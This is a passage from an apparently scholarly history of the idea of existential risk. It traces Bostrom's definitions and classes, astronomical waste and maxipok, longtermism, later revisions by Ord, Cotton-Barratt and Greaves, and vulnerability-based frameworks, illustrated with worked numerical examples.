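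Bostrom did not count the heat death of the universe as an existential catastrophe, because our descendants might by then have realised much of their potential. He thought such an ending may be the best we can hope for. Slow extinction through infertility, as in Cousin de Grainville's 1805 novel, fits none of his four classes well. It is too gradual to be a bang, and it is not a crunch because human life has to continue in a crunch. Bostrom mentioned declining fertility only among the dangers he had dismissed as improbable.

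Bostrom dismissed voluntary extinction for the same reason, but added that if it really were better not to exist, collective suicide would not be an existential disaster. His category of bangs therefore assumes that being alive is not worse than being dead, which some of the pessimists who had worried Leslie would deny.

The definition also leaves out anything from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's examples include a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, and a worldwide dark age that eventually ends. He thought a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be terminal only for the cities it destroyed. The number of deaths alone does not decide whether a catastrophe is existential. A war that killed 99 per cent of people, as in Parfit's comparison, would be existential if the survivors could never rebuild and endurable if they could, and they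 might not know which for centuries.

### The posthuman ideal

Crunches, shrieks and whimpers all involve a posthuman future that humanity misses, narrows or spoils. Bostrom had helped found the World Transhumanist Association. In *Nick Bostrom* (2001), an interview with Nanotechnology Now, he said he agreed with the tenets of transhumanism, having helped formulate them. He thought material abundance and a clean environment would be welcome, but that the profound change would come when people abolished ageing and expanded their minds.

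According to Beard and Torres, such an optimistic movement took up the study of catastrophe because the technologies that transhumanists hoped would free people from disease and death could also be the most dangerous ever made. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that scientists give up some kinds of research because of these dangers. Bostrom could not accept that as a permanent solution, because a humanity that never developed the technology for posthuman life would have suffered a crunch. He instead proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

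Bostrom judges loss by two standards that can conflict. His grid describes a terminal outcome as one that stops its victims from living "the sort of life they aspire to", but his definition of a crunch depends on what transhumanists want for them. If people remained much as they are for the next billion years, in peace, freedom and good health, he would classify this as a crunch. Yet people who do not want to become posthuman would lose nothing they aspire to, so by the grid's standard their future would not be terminal.

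*Endgame Philosophy* objects that this way of thinking makes a posthuman future seem obligatory rather than merely possible. That is a fair criticism of the classes, but it applies less to the definition, which refers to "potential" without saying what the potential is for. Someone who hopes for a just and lasting human civilisation can use the definition and ignore three of the four classes. This may be why the definition has outlasted much of the transhumanism around it. *Democratising Risk*, which criticises the field's reliance on what it calls a techno-utopian approach, acknowledges that Bostrom's definition and close variants of it are still the most popular.

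### Astronomical waste and maxipok

The welfare of future generations was only one of four reasons Bostrom gave in 2002 for treating existential risks as special. In the journal version of his paper, he also argued that humanity cannot learn from an existential disaster by trial and error, that our institutions and instincts developed in response to smaller dangers, and that markets may undersupply protection because everyone benefits from it whether they pay or not. He added that the harm is greater if we count future people, by a factor that depends on how much we discount their welfare.

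He tried to estimate that factor in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Milan Ćirković had calculated that about 10⁴⁶ potential lives are lost for every century that humanity puts off settling the galaxies. Bostrom used lower figures, which Beard and Torres summarise. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people at a time, and people live for about a century, the number of lives in each century would be

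10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³.

Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point would add an expected 10²¹ lives per century, more than a billion times as many people as have ever lived. Bostrom put the total at 10³⁸ lives per century if computers could run minds as valuable as ours. These figures hold only if people can travel between galaxies and settle around a typical star, and the largest also requires that a simulated mind can have a life worth living.

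A century of delay would cost 10²³ lives on this estimate, so it might seem that humanity should develop the technology as fast as possible. Bostrom drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If the stars stay usable for *T* years, a delay of *d* years loses only a fraction *d*/*T* of the possible lives, whereas an existential catastrophe loses almost all of them. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by Δ*p* is therefore worth a delay of

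*d* = Δ*p* × *T*.

If *T* is a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, so safety matters far more than speed to a utilitarian who counts every possible life. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that other writers typically use it for the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly.

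The calculation is irrelevant to anyone who thinks, like Jan Narveson, that people who never exist lose nothing. Speed matters more on that view, because people alive today might benefit from new technology if it came soon enough. Bostrom had raised this problem in 2002 without resolving it. If a desirable future has to include most of the people now alive, he wrote, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would come too late and count as an existential catastrophe.

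The 2002 paper also proposed a rule of thumb that Bostrom called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose that the future has an average value *G* if we avoid disaster and *B* if we do not, and that *p* is the probability of avoiding it. The expected value of the future is

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*.

If our choices can change *p* but have little effect on *G* or *B*, the best choice is the one with the highest *p*. The rule therefore treats all okay outcomes alike, which later critics attacked. Bostrom did not consider it absolute, because morality has other aims too. He contrasted it with maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Some risk of sudden extinction will remain whatever we do, so he argued that following maximin would mean acting as if extinction were about to happen.

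Bostrom thought that preventing an existential catastrophe could justify violating a country's sovereignty. He imagined a country refusing to regulate self-replicating nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, before anyone had a defence against it. If persuasion failed, he thought other states should use or threaten force, even if the country had attacked nobody. They should use no more force than necessary, and he suggested compensating the country's people. In his example the intervening states are right about the danger, but states that were wrong, or only pretended to believe in it, could use the same argument to justify a war.

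### Does the threshold belittle atrocities?

Bostrom wrote that even the worst wars and epidemics so far are, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In his view, they had not significantly changed the total amount of human happiness or suffering, or decided the long-term fate of the species. His definition also excludes genocide and the enslavement of whole peoples, because much of humanity escaped them.

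*Endgame Philosophy* calls the threshold callous and too high to be useful. The chapter cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described the Nazi concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. It argues that people who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human from the world for ever, and that this should count as a permanent loss of human potential. It also cites Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Many Indigenous people see themselves as living after an apocalypse.

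Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that calling a global risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious", and described a world war or a Nazi-style empire as extremely horrible. In the grid, genocide is terminal, like extinction, and differs from it only in scope. Sorting risks by how many people they threaten does not by itself imply that the smaller ones matter less. Whether the loss of a people drastically reduces the potential of all humanity depends on how much of that potential lies in human variety, which Bostrom did not discuss.

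The objection is stronger against maxipok, because it turns the classification into a ranking. Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration" for anyone acting on behalf of humankind, and warned against spending effort on "feel-good projects". He said in the December 2001 interview with Nanotechnology Now that the attacks of September 11 might prove "a blessing in disguise" if they led governments to prevent far worse ones. He called the attacks a tragedy, and his point was conditional, but it shows how minor several thousand deaths can seem when compared with the possible loss of everyone.

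### Where the phrase came from

The first recorded use of "existential" in English already concerned annihilation. Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015) traces it to a 1693 translation of an essay by Thomas Barlow. Barlow asked whether it is better not to exist than to be miserable, and wrote that annihilation would deprive a person of an "existential good". In the 20th century the word became associated with existentialism, the philosophy of individual freedom and responsibility. According to Oxford University Press's blog (2024), an "existential crisis" has historically been a crisis about the meaning and purpose of a person's life. In the 1950s, the theologian Paul Tillich called the risk of religious faith existential in this personal sense.

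In *Existential risk*, Bloom, Pace and colleagues credit Bostrom's 2002 paper with introducing the term in its modern sense, but he was using it a year earlier. In the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he announced a draft about "what I call 'existential risks'", which suggests he thought the phrase was his own. He then announced *Existential Risks* (2001) to an email list for transhumanists on 12 May. The abstract he posted there mentioned the potential of "human civilization". The published definition changed this to the potential of all intelligent life that originates on earth, which more clearly includes our successors.

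The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was using the phrase at about the same time. In "Re: Keeping AI at bay" (2001), a message to the same list, he complained that people who could not tolerate any existential risk treated a 60 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk as equally disastrous. The archive places his message before Bostrom's announcement, though it may have come after Bostrom's talk in April. He did not define the term, so he evidently expected the other members to understand it.

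They could have guessed what "existential risk" meant from "existential threat". That phrase began to spread during the Cold War and became common in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk*, which is a weak source for the history of a word. "Existential risk" was also broader than "omnicide", so an institute could use it for asteroids, engineered viruses and permanent dictatorships without changing its name or its subject.

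The first people to adopt it were mostly transhumanists. In February 2002 Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, recommended Bostrom's paper in "Re: Top 10 ways the world will end" (2002) as one of the "more definitive works" on the subject. The short form "x-risk" came later. The earliest example found by Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, is the headline of IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007).

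Money and institutions probably did more than the wording to keep the phrase in use. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur who helped start the Cambridge centre, was giving about 500,000 dollars a year to existential risk research by 2014. Beard and Torres think funding was perhaps effective altruism's most important contribution to the field. Somerville had also founded an organisation to prevent omnicide, but no comparable funding or institutions grew up around his word. Even so, most scholars did not adopt Bostrom's phrase. *Endgame Philosophy* found that it was still rare in academic databases in March 2020.

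By then "existential threat" was familiar from politics. Grist reported that Joe Biden, Elizabeth Warren and other candidates for the 2020 Democratic nomination were using it to describe climate change. Bostrom's 2002 paper had listed runaway warming among the "bangs", his term for sudden disasters that cause extinction, but gave moderate warming as an example of an endurable risk.

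## 2013 to 2020: the definition rewritten three times

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced the classes of existential risk he had introduced in 2002 (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) with four new ones. He also reworded the definition. An existential risk was now one that could cause the "premature extinction" of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development.

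The word "premature" excludes extinction after humanity has realised a good part of its potential. Bostrom had excluded heat death in 2002, and he now called such a late extinction an existential success. The word "desirable" makes explicit that the lost future has to be a good one, so people with different values may disagree about what counts as an existential risk.

Bostrom also redrew his grid, changing the widest scope from "global" to "pan-generational", which means affecting all or almost all future generations. A disease that permanently disabled everyone alive but spared their children would arguably have been global and terminal in the old grid. It is not an existential catastrophe in the new one, because later generations escape it.

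### Technological maturity instead of posthumanity

In 2002, three of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk depended on whether humanity became posthuman. In 2013 he based the classes on technological maturity instead, which he defined as having close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation could presumably settle other solar systems with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build conscious machines.

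Comparing the two sets of definitions gives a rough conversion.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and cannot be put right | Shriek, and some whimpers |
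| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Other whimpers, and late bangs |

Slow extinction through infertility fitted none of the old classes, because bangs had to be sudden. It now counts as human extinction. A sudden disaster that kills a mature civilisation, formerly a bang, now counts as subsequent ruination. Whimpers fall into two of the new classes, depending on when the damage was done. If competition among machine minds was already bound to destroy what we value when humanity reached maturity, Bostrom calls the result an "ephemeral realization", a kind of flawed realization. If the trouble comes later and from outside, for example from hostile extraterrestrials, it is subsequent ruination.

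The 2002 category of crunches and the 2013 category of permanent stagnation are similar, but some futures fit only one of them. A posthuman society that stopped advancing well short of technological maturity would be stagnant but could not be a crunch. People who had mature technology and chose to stay biologically human would count as a crunch under the 2002 definition. Under the 2013 definition they would not be stagnant, and whether their future was flawed would depend on how much they were missing. Bostrom's transhumanism was less prominent by 2013, but he still thought that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

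He distinguished three kinds of stagnation. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, level off, or collapse and recover repeatedly. The endless cycle is the least plausible. Its cause would have to be strong enough to destroy civilisation every time but never strong enough to kill everyone, and no later civilisation could learn to avoid it. If each cycle had even a 5 per cent chance of ending in extinction or in lasting progress, the chance that humanity would still be in the cycle after 100 rounds would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

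Bostrom described extinction and stagnation in factual terms, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. Yet he still counted a peaceful, unchanging society as a catastrophe if its technology stays well short of maturity. He had called this a crunch in 2002 and now called it a plateau, a form of stagnation. His reason was that mature technology could support vastly more lives, and much longer and better ones. This argument also relies on a value judgement, and someone who rejects that judgement has no reason to regard the plateau as a catastrophe.

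He had a better argument for readers who do not share his values. We may not yet know what is most worth wanting, so we should leave the choice to descendants with sounder judgement, better coordination and more technology, provided that their values do not go wrong. Even if everyone agreed on a wish for the future and a genie could grant it, the wish might be a terrible mistake. This is a reason to avoid both extinction and a permanent plateau, without having to add up future happiness.

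### Expected value and existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who both worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, argued in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) that the word "permanent" in his definition causes problems. They began with a case the definition handles correctly, in which a totalitarian regime rules the world for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the catastrophe. Bostrom's definition instead counts the regime's takeover, which did most of the damage.

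Even if humanity has a slight chance of escaping the takeover, we have the same reasons to prevent it, so it would be strange to deny that it is an existential catastrophe. But if people later escape and recover, the loss was not permanent, and it would be strange to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential is a matter of degree, and defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

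To find the expected value of the future, multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, made the fraction more precise by comparing the loss with what humanity would lose by dying out at once, but painlessly. An event is an existential catastrophe if

(*E*₀ − *E*₁) / (*E*₀ − *E*ₓ) > α,

where *E*₀ is the expected value without the event, *E*₁ is the expected value given the event, and *E*ₓ is the expected value given immediate extinction. Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, suggested 90 per cent for α but thought 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The formula assumes that extinction would be very bad. Someone who agrees with Narveson that people who never exist lose nothing might still dread a permanent dictatorship, but would need to measure it against something else.

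A definition based on expected value also covers some temporary disasters. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an enormous number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the expected loss is as great as from extinction, although humanity's later prospects are unaffected. She suggests requiring permanence for anyone who wants to exclude such cases. According to Beard and Torres, the move to expected value also drew attention to futures worse than extinction, in which suffering outweighs everything good. Researchers call the risk of suffering on that scale an s-risk.

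Expected value can also rise, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord called the opposite of an existential catastrophe an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They called the chance of one "existential hope". The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe, if it was unlikely beforehand.

It is less clear that existential hope gives people anything new to do. Greaves points out that if success and failure are both quite possible, and far apart in value, anything that makes success more likely both increases existential hope and reduces existential risk. The two concepts differ when one outcome is nearly certain. If success is almost assured, for example, failure would be a catastrophe, but success would hardly improve on what people already expected.

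### Effective altruism and the word "longtermism"

Ord had come to existential risk from work on global poverty. He co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise part of their income to effective charities. By April 2020 they had pledged more than $1.5 billion, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), an interview with Ord about his book of the same name. Most of that money was meant for other causes, but the effective altruism movement that grew up around such pledges also funded research on existential risk.

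The movement supported Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) in California. It also helped found the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute (2014) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (2016). Greaves set up the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford in 2018. Some of the grants were far larger than any the field had received before. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, offered Bostrom's institute up to about 13 million pounds over three years.

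Effective altruists choose causes by asking how important a problem is, how easily people can make progress on it and how few are already trying. The last question can favour a less likely danger over a more likely one. Beard and Torres say this led many effective altruists to work on controlling advanced AI and preventing engineered pandemics rather than on nuclear war or climate change, which already had large communities of experts. Nuclear war stayed on the list of dangers, but a smaller share of the new money went to it.

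Many effective altruists became concerned about existential risk through one argument. If everyone's welfare counts equally, and most people who will ever live have not been born yet, the best way to help people may be to improve the distant future. Beard and Torres credit the philosopher Nick Beckstead with this argument and say he called it "longtermism" in his doctoral thesis. Beckstead (2013) certainly defended the view in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He also distinguished "targeted" efforts against a particular danger from "broad" ones, such as improving education and political institutions.

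The word "longtermism", however, seems to be William MacAskill's. In *'Longtermism'* (2019), MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of the movement, writes that he proposed it in October 2017, after Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had started discussing what to call the view. He quotes the main claim of Beckstead's thesis and calls it similar to a strong form of longtermism, but he does not trace the name to it. MacAskill's account is first-hand and gives a date, so Beard and Torres probably applied the name to an idea that came before it.

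MacAskill wanted a new word because people had been calling longtermists "people interested in x-risk reduction". That was misleading, since someone might want to prevent extinction purely for the sake of people alive today. Someone else might care about the distant future but think the best way to improve it is to change political institutions. He also noticed that most people took "existential risk" to mean only extinction.

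He then weakened his definition of longtermism. In 2017 he defined it as the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most in judging what we do. By 2021 he defined it as the view that improving that future is "a key moral priority of our time", and reserved the name "strong longtermism" for the claim that it is *the* key priority. He expected the public to accept the weaker claim and resist the stronger one, and pointed out that environmentalists do not have to believe that the environment always comes first.

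### Ord's definition and the return of other reasons

In *The Precipice*, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens this destruction. This definition does not use expected value. He told the Future of Life Institute that the wording was a simplification. He was writing for general readers, who might have been put off by a definition in terms of probabilities.

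He used "potential" to mean the value of the best futures humanity could realistically bring about. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three ways to lose it: extinction, a collapse humanity cannot recover from, and a dystopia it cannot escape. The list does not mention technological maturity, so a reader can understand it without Bostrom's account of where civilisation ought to be heading.

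Like Bostrom, Ord did not limit "humanity" to *Homo sapiens*. He included successors that could fulfil the same potential, but not an unrelated intelligent species that might evolve after we had gone. *Are existential risks just about humanity* records that he did not mean to exclude the value of other animals or the environment. He singled out humanity because only humans can act on moral reasons, and so protect other species from disasters that would otherwise wipe them out.

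The moral argument changed more than the definition did. In 2013 Bostrom had calculated what was at stake even if nobody ever left the earth. If a billion people can live here at a time, for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the number of future lives is

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶.

Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a hundred million. He also considered a future with 10⁵² simulated lives. Even if that future had only a 1 per cent chance of being possible, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His figures give 10³⁰. The slip hardly matters to the argument, but it shows how hard it is for readers to check such numbers by intuition.

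Some critics think results like these refute the method. If we should always prefer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, a stranger could take your wallet by promising to create a vast amount of happiness, since you could never be certain he was lying. Philosophers call this case Pascal's mugging. Ord was uneasy too, telling the Future of Life Institute that the argument from huge numbers had always seemed to him "a bit like a trick", and that people in the humanities found it alarming.

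He therefore offered several independent reasons and asked readers to accept any one of them. An existential catastrophe would almost certainly be terrible for the people alive at the time. It would break a partnership between generations, in which each inherits the work of those before it and passes it on. It would show humanity to be reckless and impatient, like a person who risks the rest of their life for the next few hours. And if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, it would destroy something very rare.

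Most of these reasons were older than effective altruism. The scientists who warned about fallout in the 1950s were mainly concerned with the suffering of the living. In 2013, Bostrom had briefly mentioned duties to our ancestors and quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 described the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves our loyalty. Ord put such reasons at the front of his case, though he said the argument from future generations still moved him most.

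### Two meanings of "existential security"

Ord also gave the field a goal, which he called existential security: a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". It is not enough for the risk to be fairly low. If it stays at 10 per cent per century, humanity has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 0.003 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, the chance of surviving for ever is

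(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 81 per cent.

*What is existential security* concludes that the yearly risk must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable. A falling risk may not be enough. If it were 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries would be 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks towards zero. The risk has to fall fast enough that its sum over all future centuries is finite. A stable risk also adds up over time, as Laplace observed of comet collisions, but if it is low enough, humanity may survive for billions of years.

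In the same year, the political scientist Nathan Sears used the phrase differently. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a framework for security policy that would protect humankind as a whole, whereas national security protects a state and human security protects individuals. Sears limited the framework to threats that people create, and he included the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. He warned that treating such threats as matters of national security could make them worse. In an arms race, for example, each state may feel safer after building weapons that endanger everyone.

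An asteroid survey would therefore contribute to existential security in Ord's sense but fall outside Sears's framework. The two can also conflict over what counts as success. If a government adopted Sears's priorities but the danger remained high, Ord would say that humanity had not yet reached security. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with breaking new ground by openly applying the logic of security to the whole of humanity. They ask in the subtitle whether this would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The worry is fair, because governments have often used security to justify exceptional measures.

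Sears died in 2023, but his usage is still in use. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) presents existential security as an emerging framework in security studies and cites Sears for it. It also describes existential security as a state of "high security" against threats to humanity, which is close to Ord's meaning.

### One dictatorship, four definitions

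Suppose that a dictatorship unexpectedly takes over the world. It has a 10 per cent chance of ever ending, and after fifty years it does end. Let a free future be worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship nothing, and leave aside all other dangers. Fifty years are too short to make much difference to the value of a very long future, so the expected values are:

- before the takeover: 100
- under the dictatorship: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10
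- after its fall: 100

| Definition | Was the takeover an existential catastrophe? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | No | Humanity's potential was not permanently curtailed |
| Bostrom, 2013 | No | The destruction of potential was not permanent |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015 | Yes | Expected value fell by 90 per cent |
| Ord, 2020 | Probably not | A free future stayed realistically within reach |

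Under the 2015 definition, the fall of the regime was also an existential eucatastrophe, because it raised the expected value tenfold. Under Bostrom's definitions, people living in the dictatorship could say only that an existential catastrophe had probably happened. They could not learn that it hadn't until the regime fell. If the regime had never fallen, the takeover would have been an existential catastrophe under all four definitions.

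The verdict under Ord's 2020 definition depends on what "potential" means. Greaves considers a similar dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of ending and rejects two possible meanings. If potential is the value of the best future still possible, however unlikely, hardly anything can destroy it, since some improbable event might always restore what was lost. If it is the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible, the definition may leave out dictatorships, which are dangerous because people do not act that way. She concludes that potential should mean expected value, which would change the verdict from "probably not" to "yes" and make Ord's two definitions equivalent.

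The 2015 definition has difficulties of its own. Suppose the takeover had been 95 per cent likely for years. The expected value beforehand would have been 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5, so the takeover would have removed only about a third of it. The existential catastrophe would then have been whatever made the dictatorship so likely. If the regime later removed the last chance of escape, expected value would fall from 10 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count that as a second existential catastrophe, although it would destroy only about a ninth as much value as the first.

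The definition also depends on which kind of probability it uses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant objective probabilities. But if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the dictatorship was always certain to fall, so the takeover barely reduced the expected value of the future. Greaves prefers probabilities based on the available evidence, but these raise another problem. If a regime is secretly permanent and its subjects find out, their estimate of the future's value collapses, even though the discovery did no damage. She therefore asks what an event would cause, rather than what it would be evidence of.

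These disagreements affect the labels more than the advice. On Bostrom's definitions, the takeover brings a 90 per cent chance of losing 100 units of value, while on the 2015 definition it brings a certain loss of 90. The expected loss is the same, so preventing the takeover is worth the same, and all four definitions count it as a grave existential risk before it happens.

This may be why no revision has fully replaced the one before. Greaves found in 2023 that most of the literature still defined existential catastrophe by the loss of potential, and she thought Bostrom's version was probably the most cited. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi define an existential risk in Bostrom's words from 2013, although they argue against his maxipok rule and compare actions by their expected value. Some writers have also followed Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 advice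 to say "extinction risk" when they mean only extinction, as in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum.

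## From single dangers to vulnerable systems

While philosophers in Oxford were rewriting the definition of an existential catastrophe, other researchers were questioning the usual account of how one might happen. Most work still traced one danger to one disaster, as the scientists who warned about fallout had done. From about 2014, ecologists, lawyers, philosophers and disaster researchers objected that this left out the state of the world that the danger strikes. Beard and Torres call this work the third wave.

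A supervolcanic eruption, which throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock and ash, illustrates the problem. Its sulphur forms a haze in the stratosphere that reflects sunlight, so the ground cools and harvests fail for several years. Nobody can stop the eruption, so the older method leaves little to do except estimate how often one happens. Geologists' estimates centre on roughly once in 20,000 years. But whether people starve after the harvests fail also depends on food stocks, trade and governments, which volcanologists do not study.

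### Thresholds in nature and in society

An early alternative came from environmental science. In 2009 a group led by Johan Rockström of the Stockholm Resilience Centre proposed nine "planetary boundaries", limits on how far people should disturb processes such as the climate and the flow of phosphorus. Beyond certain thresholds, they argued, the earth might shift into a state much less suitable for civilisation. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, so the group tried to set its boundaries at a safe distance from them.

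Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, joined this idea to research on catastrophes. Instead of relying only on a safe limit, they estimate the probability of crossing the threshold, which rises as the disturbance grows. To see how this works, suppose that a scale measures the strain on the world's food supply, and that society would collapse at some level between 100 and 200, with every level equally likely. If the strain *x* falls within that range, the chance of collapse is

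(*x* − 100) / 100.

An eruption that adds 60 points to a world already at 70 brings the total to 130 and the chance of collapse to 30 per cent. In a world at 30, the same eruption brings the total to 90, and the chance of collapse is zero. Under the older method, both eruptions would count as the same risk.

Baum and Handoh drew a separate boundary for human society, because serious damage to nature need not be a catastrophe for people. For example, phosphorus from fertiliser washes off fields and feeds algae, which use up the oxygen in the water when they decay. This could do great harm to nature without endangering civilisation. But crossing the human boundary could leave far fewer people, a much poorer society, or nobody at all.

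The threshold for global society is hard to find. Ecologists can watch a lake turn from clear to murky and study hundreds of others like it, but there is only one global society and it has never collapsed. Beard and Torres call the framework important but underdeveloped, and say that researchers have applied it only informally.

### One remedy for several dangers

Avin, Wintle and colleagues at Cambridge identified three ingredients of a global catastrophe in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018): a system that people need for survival fails, the failure spreads worldwide, and nobody prevents it or limits the damage. A super-eruption has all three. Food production fails under the haze, winds spread the haze worldwide, and nobody has prepared a food supply that can do without normal sunlight. A drought that ruins one country's harvest is not a global catastrophe because it has no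 way to spread worldwide.

Avin and colleagues list critical systems ranging from the chemistry of living cells to electricity and policing. Harm can spread through air and water, through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and some ideas. Preparations can fail because individuals misjudge a danger, people do not trust each other, an institution has bad incentives, or governments do not cooperate. Avin and colleagues cite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of bad incentives, since the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

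Avin and colleagues then sorted eight possible catastrophes in a grid by the critical systems they would affect and how they would spread. An asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war are unrelated events, but all three could starve people by blocking sunlight. Producing food without sunlight would help against all three, while deflecting asteroids helps against only one. Such food production may therefore deserve more attention than someone studying any one of these dangers would give it. Avin and colleagues add that whether it is the best investment also depends on its cost, its effectiveness and how likely each danger is.

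They left failures of preparation out of the grid because there were too many combinations. A pandemic that starts because governments neglected to monitor animal diseases, for example, needs a different remedy from one that escapes from a laboratory. They also suggested looking for critical systems in the histories of smaller societies, and cited Easter Island, whose people are supposed to have ruined themselves by cutting down their palms. The evidence for that story is now much weaker. A 2024 study of ancient DNA found no sign that the island's population had collapsed before Europeans arrived.

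### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers have long distinguished an earthquake from the disaster it causes. The earthquake is the hazard, badly constructed buildings are a vulnerability, and people are exposed if they live in those buildings near the fault. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a paper from 2018, applied this to the whole of humanity:

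existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The formula multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Nobody has units for calculating the product, but the formula expresses the claim that reducing any factor reduces the risk, and that the risk disappears if any factor is zero. In Beard and Torres's reading of the supervolcano case, the eruption is the hazard, the possible failure of farming worldwide is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight is the exposure that connects them. People can't reduce the hazard, but they can lower the risk by making farming less vulnerable.

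Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them. Some are unavoidable, such as the need for food. Others exist because people have failed to act, for example by not building a warning system for super-eruptions or developing foods that could get them through a volcanic winter. Still others result from what people have done, such as planting the same few staple crops everywhere, which makes the food supply easier to disrupt. Governments also maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose. A country that keeps missiles ready to launch as soon as its sensors detect an attack accepts a greater risk of accidental war in return for a more convincing deterrent.

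The "boring apocalypses" of the title are catastrophes without a spectacular cause. If society is fragile enough, an ordinary shock might start a chain of failures that ends in permanent collapse. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, similarly argues that eruptions much smaller than Ord's supervolcanoes could be catastrophic if they disrupted critical infrastructure. In 2010 a modest eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace for about a week. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was far larger but disrupted air travel much less. These cases show that the size of a hazard can be a poor guide to the disruption it causes, but the flights resumed, and a week without them is far less severe than the end of civilisation.

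Liu and colleagues look for evidence of a longer chain in the fall of past civilisations, but their case is less settled than the formula suggests. They describe such collapses as slow and undramatic, yet they also quote the historian Niall Ferguson, who thinks civilisations can fall as suddenly as a sandcastle after one grain too many. Past collapses were also regional, and people elsewhere carried on. Liu and colleagues answer that once-separate societies now form a single system. That makes a worldwide collapse easier to imagine, although the same connections allow unharmed regions to send help.

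Bostrom adopted the word "vulnerability" in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He asked whether some future technology might devastate civilisation by default while states have a limited ability to police individuals and cooperate with each other, and people's motives vary widely. Beard and Torres think he still put the hazard first, since he named each kind of vulnerability after an imagined technology. "Easy nukes", for instance, are weapons of mass destruction that almost anyone could make.

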